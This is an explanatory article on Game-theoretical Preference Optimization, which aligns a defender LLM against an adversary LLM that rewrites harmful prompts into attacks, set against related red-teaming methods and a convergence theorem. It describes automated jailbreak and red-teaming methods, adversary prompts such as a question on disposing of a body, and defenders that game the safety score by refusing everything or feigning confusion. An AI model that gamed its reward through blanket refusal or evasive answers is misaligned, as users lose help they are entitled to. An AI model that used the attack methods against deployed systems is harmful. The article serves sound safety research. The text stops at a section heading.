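# Aligning a Language Model Through a Two-Player Game Between a Prompt-Writing Adversary and a Defender

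## Why train against a model that writes the prompts

Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO) is a method for aligning a large language model, which means training it to answer the way people want. It does this by setting the model against a second language model. The second model, the adversary, writes prompts. The model under training, the defender, answers them, and a scoring model grades the answers. The adversary earns a reward when the defender answers badly, and the defender earns one when it answers well, so as the defender improves, the adversary has to find new prompts that still cause trouble. Its authors have so far tried it only on safety, where a bad answer is a harmful one. (Several other methods share the abbreviation.)

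Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, a preprint released in June. The thirteen authors work mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, Northwestern University and ByteDance Research. The revised version, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), has the same title and appeared in November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing. Both versions have the same method and main safety results, but the later one's main text adds a test of general answer quality and a claim to be the first work of its kind.

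### How RLHF works

GPO changes one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard three-step method for turning a raw language model into an assistant.

It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers.

Then they build a reward model, a stand-in for human judgement. People look at two answers to the same prompt $x$ and mark one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. If the prompt asks for help with a crime, the chosen answer would normally be the refusal. The reward model gives any answer a score $r(x, y)$, and its training lowers this loss:

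$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers get the same score, $\sigma$ of the difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, $\sigma$ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the reward model learns to rank answers to the same prompt.

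In the third step, the language model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. GPO uses the usual algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. PPO samples some answers and compares their scores with those predicted by a second network, the critic. It makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and those that score below it less likely. PPO also keeps each step small. Once an update has changed the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by more than a set fraction, which Zheng and colleagues set at 20%, pushing it further in that direction brings no gain.

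The whole third step pursues one objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y)\ -\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big)$$

The objective is the average score of the model $\pi_\theta$'s answers to prompts $x$ drawn from a fixed set $D$, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each of the model's own answers, we divide the probability the model now gives it by the probability the SFT model gave it, then average the logarithms of these ratios. An answer that has become 50 times as likely contributes log 50, about 3.9, each time it comes up. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drifting is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange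 answers that the reward model overrates, since people only compared fairly ordinary ones.

### What a fixed set of prompts leaves out

GPO replaces $D$. Everything in the objective is an average over those prompts, which people mostly wrote in advance.

Suppose $D$ holds 1,000 blunt requests for dangerous instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Early in training, the model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses. The refusals score higher, so PPO makes refusing more likely. Eventually the model refuses all 1,000. Every answer it samples then scores about 0.99, and the critic predicts about 0.99. Further training on $D$ changes the model very little, because PPO learns from the difference between the score and the prediction, which is now almost zero.

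A user might ask the same question as part of a short story about a chemist. That prompt isn't in $D$, so the objective gives it no weight, and the model could answer it in full without changing its training score. The model may well refuse anyway, because models generalize across prompts, but the training doesn't check whether it does.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a static prompt set can make performance level off because the reward model stops distinguishing between answers. They also argue that a good prompt set would have to change with the model, targeting in each round whatever the model currently gets wrong. Developers could already expand a prompt set, for instance by paraphrasing old prompts or making them harder, but those methods mostly follow fixed rules and don't adapt to where the particular model fails. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which describes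 a later attacker-defender method, is motivated by the same concern, that training a model to refuse known bad prompts is a static defence that falls behind as new attacks appear.

The argument seems right, and it is strongest for safety, where people deliberately look for prompts that nobody collected. But it doesn't show that a trained adversary is the best remedy. A developer could also keep paying people to write new prompts, and Zheng and colleagues don't compare GPO with that.

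### Red teaming as a game

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before someone else does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations the American military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. For a language model, the red team writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had people write attacks against models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds of model in the study showed no such trend. GPO takes its training prompts from this work. But human red teams are slow and expensive. According to *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), manual red teaming usually requires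 dozens to hundreds of annotators working through several rounds.

If a model writes the attacks instead, and keeps learning, then two models are learning with opposite aims. Game theory calls this a zero-sum game when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) described ordinary language-model training in game-theoretic terms a few months before GPO, and Yang Liu and Hang Li worked on both papers. The earlier paper treats the user as player one and the model as player two. RLHF holds player one's behaviour fixed, which leaves an ordinary learning problem for a single player, while GPO lets player one learn as well.

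A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In football penalties, for example, a kicker who always shoots left will soon face a goalkeeper who always dives left, and should then start shooting right. But if both choose left or right with equal probability, neither can do better by changing alone, assuming the kicker is equally good on both sides.

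*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives a safety reason for training this way. It sets up a similar game in which the reward is negative only when the defender's response is unsafe. At a Nash equilibrium of that game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The defender can always keep its payoff at zero or above by answering safely, so its payoff at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair wouldn't be at equilibrium. This result describes an ideal end point that training may not get near, and "safe" here means safe according to the reward model.

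### From a fixed target to two learners

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could write the prompts for red teaming. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. When simply prompted for a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher generated half a million, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.

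Then they trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's replies were offensive. They again added a KL penalty, this time to keep the question-writer from repeating a single successful question. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked very well, so the question-writer mostly produced that question. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as those written by paid human adversaries.

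The chatbot never changed, so the invisibility questions kept working and training gave the writer no incentive to try others. A defender that learns would eventually learn to handle them. GPO also rewards the adversary for diversity, so it doesn't rely on the defender alone. Perez and colleagues had themselves suggested training the attacker and the target jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another learns to spot it.

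They also pointed out a limit that joint training does not remove. An adversary rewarded by a classifier can only find the kinds of harm that the classifier can detect, however long the two models play. A hate speech classifier, for example, won't detect misinformation. With GPO, people no longer have to think of the prompts, but the outcome depends heavily on the reward model.

MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), published in November 2023, trained both the adversary and the target. Ge and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 2,400 attack prompts they had written by hand, 700 of which they held out for testing. In each round, the adversary sees attacks that worked before and writes similar ones. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The adversary is then trained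 on the attacks that drew unsafe answers, and the target on its answers that passed a threshold on both scores. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7% compared with a model that had only limited safety training, and helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

Both of MART's models learn by supervised fine-tuning, imitating the examples that passed the filter. The scores only determine which examples pass. The target's unsafe answers are left out of its training data, so it isn't trained against giving them again. Reinforcement learning also uses the bad answers and takes into account how bad they are. Filtering can also leave too little training data. In the first round, so few answers passed that Ge and colleagues had to generate extra ones by putting a safety instruction before the prompt.

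Zheng and colleagues have a different objection to MART, which is that supervised fine-tuning makes it hard to balance the abilities of attacker and defender. They could be right, but they don't compare GPO with MART, so their experiments don't test this.

### Was GPO the first?

In the EMNLP version, Zheng and colleagues survey other two-player approaches to alignment. In some, two players compete to write the answer that people would prefer. In others, the language model plays against its own reward model, or a "prover" writes solutions that a "verifier" checks. All of these work on prompts collected beforehand. Zheng and colleagues write that, as far as they know, theirs is the first work to study a two-player game from the perspective of "the interplay between prompt generation and aligned LLM". This claim is not in the 2024 preprint.

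The claim holds for the works in that survey. MART is a harder case because its attacker and target clearly adapt to each other, and Ge and colleagues describe the process as adversarial competition. But they don't set it up as a formal game with payoffs and a target equilibrium, so one could reasonably classify MART as something else.

That argument doesn't apply to *Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which a group mostly at Peking University posted that October, eight months before GPO. One language model attacks and another defends in a zero-sum game. Each side keeps a growing collection of models. In every iteration, PPO trains a new attacker against the current mix of defenders and a new defender against the current mix of attackers. A solver then uses the models' results against one another to work out how often each side should use each of its models. The training also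 includes a term that favours semantic diversity.

Ma and colleagues set up a two-player game between a prompt-writer and the model being aligned, with reinforcement learning on both sides and a Nash equilibrium as the goal. They tracked the distance from equilibrium using exploitability, the total the players could gain if each switched to its best reply to the other. Zheng and colleagues call the same quantity the Nash gap. With models of about 3 billion parameters, exploitability fell from 6.2 to roughly 0.8 over 15 iterations. These figures are best read as estimates, because nobody can compute a language model's true best reply.

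There is a partial defence. In the multi-turn dialogues that Ma and colleagues used, the opening attack came from a fixed set that people had annotated, and the attacking model wrote only the later turns. I don't think this saves the claim,

 since the later turns are prompts too, and GPO's adversary likewise starts from existing harmful prompts and rewrites them. The EMNLP reference list doesn't include Ma and colleagues, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues missed the earlier work. Ma and colleagues, for their part, claimed to be the first to study red teaming of language models from a game-theoretic perspective.

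GPO's own contribution is more modest and more practical. It keeps one adversary and one defender and updates them in place, without growing collections of models or a solver. The defender's objective is close to that of ordinary RLHF and differs mainly in where the prompts come from. This allowed Zheng and colleagues to compare GPO directly with RLHF, giving both methods the same total number of training steps.

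## How the two models are trained

In GPO, both models work on the same quantity and pull it in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues write the defender as $\pi$ and the adversary as $\mu$, and set up the game as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ J(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y)\ -\ \beta_{\mathrm{div}}\,R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big]$$

In safety training, $r(x,y)$ is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the defender's answer $y$ to the adversary's prompt $x$ is safe. The diversity reward $R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)$ is higher when the prompt differs from the adversary's earlier prompts, and $\beta_{\mathrm{div}}$ sets its weight. The defender is trained to increase $J$, while the adversary is trained to decrease it, either by getting an unsafe answer or by writing a prompt unlike its earlier ones. The diversity reward depends only on the prompt, so the defender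 can't influence it and is trained on $r$ alone.

Zheng and colleagues don't specify which model gave answers the score $r$ during training. They write that such scores often come from Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, or from classifiers trained on the ToxiGen dataset, but their list of settings also includes a reward model trained on human preferences. Their training plots run from 0 to 1, which suggests a classifier. The choice of model affects which objections apply to GPO.

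### One round

In round $t$, the defender receives prompts from the previous round's adversary, samples answers and learns from their scores:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_{t-1}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Apart from the source of the prompts, the defender's objective differs from the RLHF objective only in its KL penalty, which measures drift from the previous round's defender instead of from the SFT model. The penalty therefore limits how far the defender moves in one round but not over the whole run. After ten rounds of modest changes, the defender could be a long way from where it started, even if the penalty was small in every round. This matters less in a short run.

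The adversary receives an existing harmful prompt and rewrites it. The defender answers the new prompt, and the adversary learns from the answer's safety score and its own diversity reward. Both versions of the paper print the update as

$$\mu_t = \arg\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y) - \beta_{\mathrm{div}}R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{t-1})$$

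The KL term in the adversary's objective has the wrong sign and should be added. Because the adversary minimizes this objective, subtracting the penalty rewards it for moving away from its previous version. The safety score can only fall from 1 to 0, while the KL divergence can become very large, so the adversary would do best by changing as much as possible, regardless of the effect on its prompts. Zheng and colleagues describe the term as a way to limit abrupt shifts, and the adversary's published prompts are fluent English, so the error is almost certainly in the write-up and not in the training.

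The algorithm printed in the paper updates both models in parallel, each against the other's previous version. In the experiments, however, the two models took turns, with the defender training for 200 steps, then the adversary for 400, and so on.

### The set-up

Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Zheng and colleagues trained the defender with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 53,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, covering topics such as mathematics and coding. This produced an ordinary assistant with no special safety training.

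The adversary first learned only to rewrite prompts in varied styles. Zheng and colleagues took harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write four variations on each, and built about 20,000 pairs of prompts from these for the adversary to imitate. Reinforcement learning, with 40,000 rewritten harmful prompts as inputs, then taught it which rewrites cause trouble.

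In the formula for the game, the adversary samples $x$ without a seed prompt, but in practice it samples $x$ given one. People still have to supply the seeds, so the adversary starts from whatever those people thought to ask.

For a second experiment, the adversary instead learned to rewrite plain harmful requests as jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. It trained on 2,239 examples from the Salad-Bench benchmark.

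During the game, the adversary had twice the defender's learning rate and took twice as many steps per turn. The diversity coefficient $\beta_{\mathrm{div}}$ was 5. Training ran on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, which is a small setup for language-model training.

Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, but their plots suggest that it was very low. The plots end at step 800, and background colours mark which model was training at each point, so the axis seems to count both models' steps. If so, the run consisted of 200 defender steps, 400 adversary steps and 200 more defender steps. The defender would have trained first against an adversary that could only paraphrase, then once against a trained adversary, which would not have trained again in response. The experiments would therefore have tested only about a round and a half of a method whose appeal lies in repetition.

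### Keeping the adversary from repeating itself

The diversity reward, which makes repetition costly for the adversary, has two halves, one for wording and one for meaning.

The wording half uses SelfBLEU. BLEU is a measure from machine translation that checks how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference text. SelfBLEU applies the same check to a model's own output, so here the reference texts are all the prompts the adversary has already written. Zheng and colleagues compute it for runs of one to five words, average the results and put a minus sign in front:

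$$R_{\mathrm{SelfBLEU}}(x) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathrm{SelfBLEU}_X(x,n)$$

An adversary could get around this by asking the same thing in different words. The other half therefore uses a sentence-embedding model $\phi$, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is minus the cosine similarity between the new prompt and each earlier one, a measure that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

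$$R_{\mathrm{Embedding}}(x) = -\sum_{x'\in X}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

$R_{\mathrm{div}}$ is the average of the two halves.

As printed, the two halves of $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ are badly out of proportion. SelfBLEU stays between 0 and 1, but the embedding formula adds up similarities over every earlier prompt. With 1,000 earlier prompts and a typical similarity of 0.3, it comes to −300, which would far outweigh both SelfBLEU and the safety score. The code presumably takes an average, which would make a coefficient of 5 large but not unreasonable. If the adversary then finds wording that lowers SelfBLEU from 0.6 to 0.4, with the meaning equally novel, $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ rises by 0.1 and the adversary gains 0.5. It would gain the same by cutting the probability of a safe answer from 0.9 to 0.4.

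Rewarding a red-teaming model for diversity predates this work, though Zheng and colleagues call this mechanism novel in their introduction. The 2024 preprint describes such rewards as crucial when training red-teaming models by reinforcement learning, and cites *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, which Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues had posted earlier that year. The EMNLP version still cites that work but omits the sentence about diversity rewards.

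To show why the diversity reward is needed, Zheng and colleagues give two examples of what happened without it. The adversary turned a seed prompt about what taking LSD feels like into a question about how to dispose of a body without leaving a trace. It turned another seed prompt, about precautions when assembling a bomb, into almost exactly the same question. With the reward, the LSD prompt became a question about combining acid with THC, and the bomb prompt became a request for online forums about bomb-making.

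The collapse makes sense given the objective, which doesn't refer to the seed. If one question lowers the safety score more than any other, it is the best rewrite of every seed. Oddly, the question no longer worked, and the defender gave a harmless answer in both examples. This would be expected if the run ended on a defender turn, after the defender had learned to handle the question and before the adversary had a turn to find another. Two hand-picked examples can't show how common this was.

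### Winning by refusing everything

A defender can score close to the maximum for safety on every prompt just by refusing to answer, because a refusal is safe. GPO's training prompts all start from harmful ones, so the defender rarely gets a request it should help with.

Refusing everything is an equilibrium of the game, so the problem isn't only a gap in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives every refusal a score of 1. A defender that always refuses can't do better, whatever the adversary writes. The adversary can't lower the score, so it writes whatever earns the most for diversity. Neither model gains by changing its strategy alone. There may be better equilibria, with a defender that is both safe and helpful, but the objective doesn't rank them higher.

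*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, presents Self-RedTeam, a method that closes this loophole by adding harmless prompts. Half of its 26,000 seed prompts are harmful, and the other half only look harmful. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, making the harmful prompts stealthier and the harmless ones look more suspicious. The defender receives the rest unchanged.

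The defender then earns or loses a fixed amount $h$ depending on whether its answer is harmful, and another amount $f$ depending on whether it was right to refuse. The attacker gets the opposite. The last column of the table below gives the score that GPO's classifier should assign if it works as intended.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Self-RedTeam's reward | GPO's safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
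| Harmful | Refusal | $+h+f$ | near 1 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | $+h-f$ | near 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | $-h-f$ | near 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful | $+h+f$ | near 1 |
| Harmless | Refusal | $+h-f$ | near 1 |

Under these rewards, a defender that refuses everything loses $f$ on every harmless prompt, and the attacker can win by making a harmless request look so dangerous that the defender refuses it. This only works if the attacker keeps harmless prompts harmless instead of, for example, turning one into a request for a weapon. Self-RedTeam therefore also rewards the attacker when its rewrite stays in the same category as the seed.

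This objection applies fully to GPO. Its defender may still have stayed helpful in spite of its objective, because it started as a helpful assistant, it trained for only a few hundred steps, and the KL penalty discouraged sudden changes. In a longer run, these factors would do less and less to keep it helpful.

### Should the game be zero-sum?

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents AdvGame, a method that also trains on harmless prompts, but the paper argues against making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's. In AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless prompts helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related topic. If the attacker finds a prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender does badly, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. A zero-sum game would reward the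 attacker for this, so it could keep provoking gibberish and never find a real safety problem.

AdvGame's remedy is to give the attacker its own goal, which is to make the defender comply when the seed prompt is harmful and deflect when it is harmless. The attacker succeeds only if the defender mistakes one kind of prompt for the other, so writing gibberish doesn't help it. A judge model also checks whether the rewritten prompt keeps the seed's meaning, and a rewrite that doesn't keep it ranks below any that does.

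This objection mostly doesn't apply to GPO if its score really came from a safety classifier. Gibberish isn't harmful, so the classifier would probably classify it as safe, and an adversary that provoked gibberish would lose. The objection would apply if the score came from a reward model trained on human preferences, since people don't like gibberish. It would also apply if Zheng and colleagues extended GPO to helpfulness and reasoning, as they hope to.

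With a safety classifier, the risk is instead that the defender can win with a useless answer. Gibberish is unlikely because it incurs a large KL penalty, but the penalty for evasion is small. One of the defender's two replies about the body was that it didn't understand the question, though the question was clear. The defender may already have given such replies before the game, since Zheng and colleagues' opening illustration shows the same stock reply as the original response to a different prompt.

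It is hard to tell how much the zero-sum reward hurts in practice, because the main ablations in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which remove one design choice at a time, don't include a zero-sum attacker. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also learns from numerical scores but uses the attacker's new goal and separate models for the two roles. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded 16.8% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 14.9% against this version of AdvGame. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, they succeeded 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 22.3% against this version. The full AdvGame method lowered the rates to 4.7% on HarmBench and 8.5% on WildJailbreak.

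On HarmBench, most of the improvement came from AdvGame's other changes, such as having the judge compare two answers, whereas Self-RedTeam scores them one at a time. On WildJailbreak, the new goal and the separate models may have helped a good deal, but the comparison can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of using different judge models. The gibberish argument is sound, but there is little evidence that it explains AdvGame's results.

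### Taking turns or training together

GPO freezes one model while the other trains. Zheng and colleagues don't argue for this choice, but it has practical advantages. Each model learns against a fixed opponent, which is easier, and only one model needs its full training state in memory at a time. This setup also makes it easy to give the adversary more training steps than the defender.

Both later methods update the two roles together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* argues that updating them in turns leaves the attacker overfitting to the weaknesses of an outdated defender, while the defender is always behind on new attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* adds that alternating updates can be inefficient and unstable.

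GPO's body question looks like a case of this. The defender didn't change for 400 steps, so a question that worked at the start of the adversary's turn still worked at the end. The question-writer trained by Perez and colleagues also faced an unchanging model, and it kept producing questions about invisibility. GPO recreates that situation in every round, which is partly why it needs a diversity reward. Self-RedTeam has no diversity reward. When its attacker trained against a frozen defender, it ended up producing variations on disinformation campaigns. Its attacks stayed varied when both roles trained together, but only if the model reasoned privately before writing each attack. Without that step, the attacks were the least diverse of all, so training both roles together isn't enough to keep attacks varied.

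Training both models at once can also be unstable. AdvGame generates its training prompts and answers with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Using the current models directly raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 4.7% to 19.9%, and that of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 49.5%. An opponent that changes at every step seems hard to learn from, which is roughly the reason for taking turns. Neither paper compares the two schedules with everything else held equal. GPO could probably get much of the benefit of simultaneous training by taking shorter turns.

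### One model or two

GPO's two models share no weights. Zheng and colleagues list the cost of training two models as a limitation of their method.

Self-RedTeam avoids most of this overhead by having one model play both roles, with a different instruction for each. It needs no more GPU memory than training the defender alone on fixed prompts, but takes 44% to 48% longer. Because the two roles push the same weights in opposite directions, the method rescales each role's learning signal separately, which the researchers found was critical.

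*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives several reasons against using one model for both roles. One is that learning to refuse as a defender can also teach the model to refuse to write attacks. There is some support for this, since the standard Llama 3.1 8B model wouldn't write attacks. The researchers instead used a copy with its safety training removed as the attacker, which was possible only because the defender was a separate model.

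They also argue that a model which writes harmful attacks when prompted in the right way is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This is a serious concern because anyone who found the attacker's instruction could use it, but "necessarily" is too strong. The harm depends on what the attacks contain, and a prompt that asks for something dangerous is usually much less dangerous than the answer. A developer could also train the finished model to refuse the attacker's role. Two models still seem safer for a developer who can afford them, which is a point in favor of GPO's simpler design.

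## What the convergence theorem proves

Zheng and colleagues write in their abstract that GPO's training converges to a Nash equilibrium, but their theorem proves this only for an idealised version of GPO in which each model can learn any behaviour exactly. The theorem also concerns the average of all the models from a run, while GPO keeps only the last pair. The result holds within those limits, but it explains very little about why an adversary would help.

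### The Nash gap

The theorem measures the distance from equilibrium with the Nash gap:

$$\mathrm{NEGap}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'}J(\pi,\mu')$$

Suppose the payoff $J$ is 0.6. If the defender could raise it to 0.75 by switching to its best reply, and the adversary could lower it to 0.5 by switching to its own, the gap is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

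After $T$ rounds, the idealised algorithm averages the defenders. For each prompt, the averaged defender $\hat\pi_T$ gives an answer the mean of the probabilities that the $T$ defenders gave it. The averaged adversary $\hat\mu_T$ does the same for prompts. The theorem is then

$$\mathrm{NEGap}(\hat\pi_T,\hat\mu_T)\le O(1/\sqrt{T})$$

so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

### Why the averages approach equilibrium

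The proof begins by solving each update exactly. If the defender can give any probability to any answer, the best trade-off between score and KL penalty is

$$\pi_t(y|x)\propto \pi_{t-1}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The defender multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ means smaller steps. The adversary follows the same rule with the sign reversed, because it wants low scores:

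$$\mu_t(x)\propto \mu_{t-1}(x)\,e^{-V_{t-1}(x)/\eta}$$

$V_{t-1}(x)$ is the average score of the previous round's defender on prompt $x$, minus any diversity reward.

This rule, known as multiplicative weights, keeps a player's regret low. Regret is how much better the player would have done, on average, by using the best single strategy throughout against the same opponents. With $N$ options, scores between 0 and 1, a uniform start and a step size $a$ (for the defender, $1/\beta$), the average regret is at most

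$$\frac{\ln N}{aT}+\frac{a}{2}$$

The first term comes from not knowing at the start which option is best. The best option begins with a probability of only $1/N$, and small steps take a long time to raise it. The second term comes from overreacting to a single round. Setting $a=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ balances the two and gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

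The last step shows that low regret implies a small Nash gap. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) gives the general argument. Each player's regret is the difference between the payoff its best fixed strategy would have earned and the payoff it received. In a zero-sum game, the received payoffs cancel when we add the two regrets, leaving only the payoffs of the best fixed strategies. Because $J$ is an average over prompts and answers, a fixed strategy earns the same average payoff against a series of opponents as against their average. The sum of the regrets is therefore the Nash gap of the averaged pair.

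Faster methods exist, such as an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, whose averages converge to equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025).

### A game with two prompts

Suppose the adversary can write only two prompts, and the defender has one safe and one unsafe answer to each. The answers have these scores:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
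|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prompt B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both players start by choosing at random, $\beta$ and $\eta$ are both 0.5, and there is no diversity reward.

On prompt A, the safe answer scores 0.8 more than the unsafe one. One update therefore multiplies the odds of a safe answer by $e^{0.8/0.5}$, or about 4.95, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.832. On prompt B the difference is 0.5, so the probability rises to 0.731. In the same round, the adversary responds to the starting defender, whose average score is 0.5 on A and 0.45 on B, by raising its share of B slightly, to 0.525. In round two it responds to the improved defender, whose average score is 0.766 on A and 0.566 on B, and raises its share of B to 0.622.

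| Round | Safe on A | Safe on B | Adversary's share of B | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.731 | 0.525 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the limit, the defender always answers safely, the adversary writes only B, and the payoff is 0.7. The defender can't do better because no answer to B scores higher. The adversary would only raise the score by switching to A.

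The pair is also at equilibrium if the defender answers A unsafely a quarter of the time. Its average score on A is then exactly 0.7, so the adversary still gains nothing by switching. The updates happen to lead to the fully safe defender, but equilibrium only guarantees an average score of at least 0.7 on every prompt.

### The defender doesn't need the adversary

The defender's update doesn't contain $\mu$. The adversary's choices determine how much each prompt counts in the defender's objective, but they scale that prompt's score and KL penalty by the same factor, so the best trade-off between the two stays the same. If the adversary wrote prompt A only one time in a million, the idealised defender would still reach 0.832 after one round and 0.961 after two. The defender's two columns would also be unchanged if the adversary never learned anything.

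Because the defender sees each prompt before it answers, its best policy is to give every prompt the highest-scoring answer, whatever the adversary does. Training on a fixed set of every possible prompt would therefore produce the same idealised defender without an adversary.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* likewise observes that the defender's problem in AdvGame doesn't depend on the attacker and splits into a separate problem for each prompt. AdvGame penalises drift from a fixed reference model, which gives each of these problems exactly one solution. The attacker's problem then has one solution as well, so the equilibrium is unique.

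This means the theorem can't explain why adversarial prompts help a real model, so the explanation has to come from what the idealised game leaves out. A training run covers only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so the adversary affects which ones the defender trains on. A neural network also uses the same weights for every answer, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. A good adversary could plausibly find prompts that improve the defender more than a fixed set would, but only experiments can show whether it does.

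AdvGame's results suggest that the difference can be large. In the idealised game, the defender would be the same whether or not the attacker was trained to find better attacks. In the experiments, when the attacker was trained only to format its output correctly, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. The rate for HarmBench attacks rose only from 4.7% to 5.1%.

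### What diversity changes

Without a diversity reward, the idealised adversary ends up writing only the prompt with the lowest score. To show what diversity does, Zheng and colleagues analyse a variant that rewards entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\mu)=-\sum_x\mu(x)\log\mu(x)$, which is higher when the adversary spreads its choices more evenly. If the bonus has weight $\gamma$, the adversary's best reply is

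$$\mu(x)\propto e^{-V(x)/\gamma}$$

In the example, a fully safe defender scores 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B. With $\gamma=0.2$, the adversary's odds of writing B rather than A are $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or about 2.72, so it writes B 73.1% of the time and A 26.9%.

The bonus also removes the equilibria in which the defender answers prompt A unsafely. Prompt A now comes up more than a quarter of the time, so an unsafe answer to it lowers the defender's payoff. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore answer both prompts safely. This is probably the most useful part of the theoretical analysis.

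Unlike GPO's actual diversity reward, entropy treats any two distinct texts as equally different, so an adversary that wrote a thousand rewordings of the same question would score well.

### From the theorem to a training run

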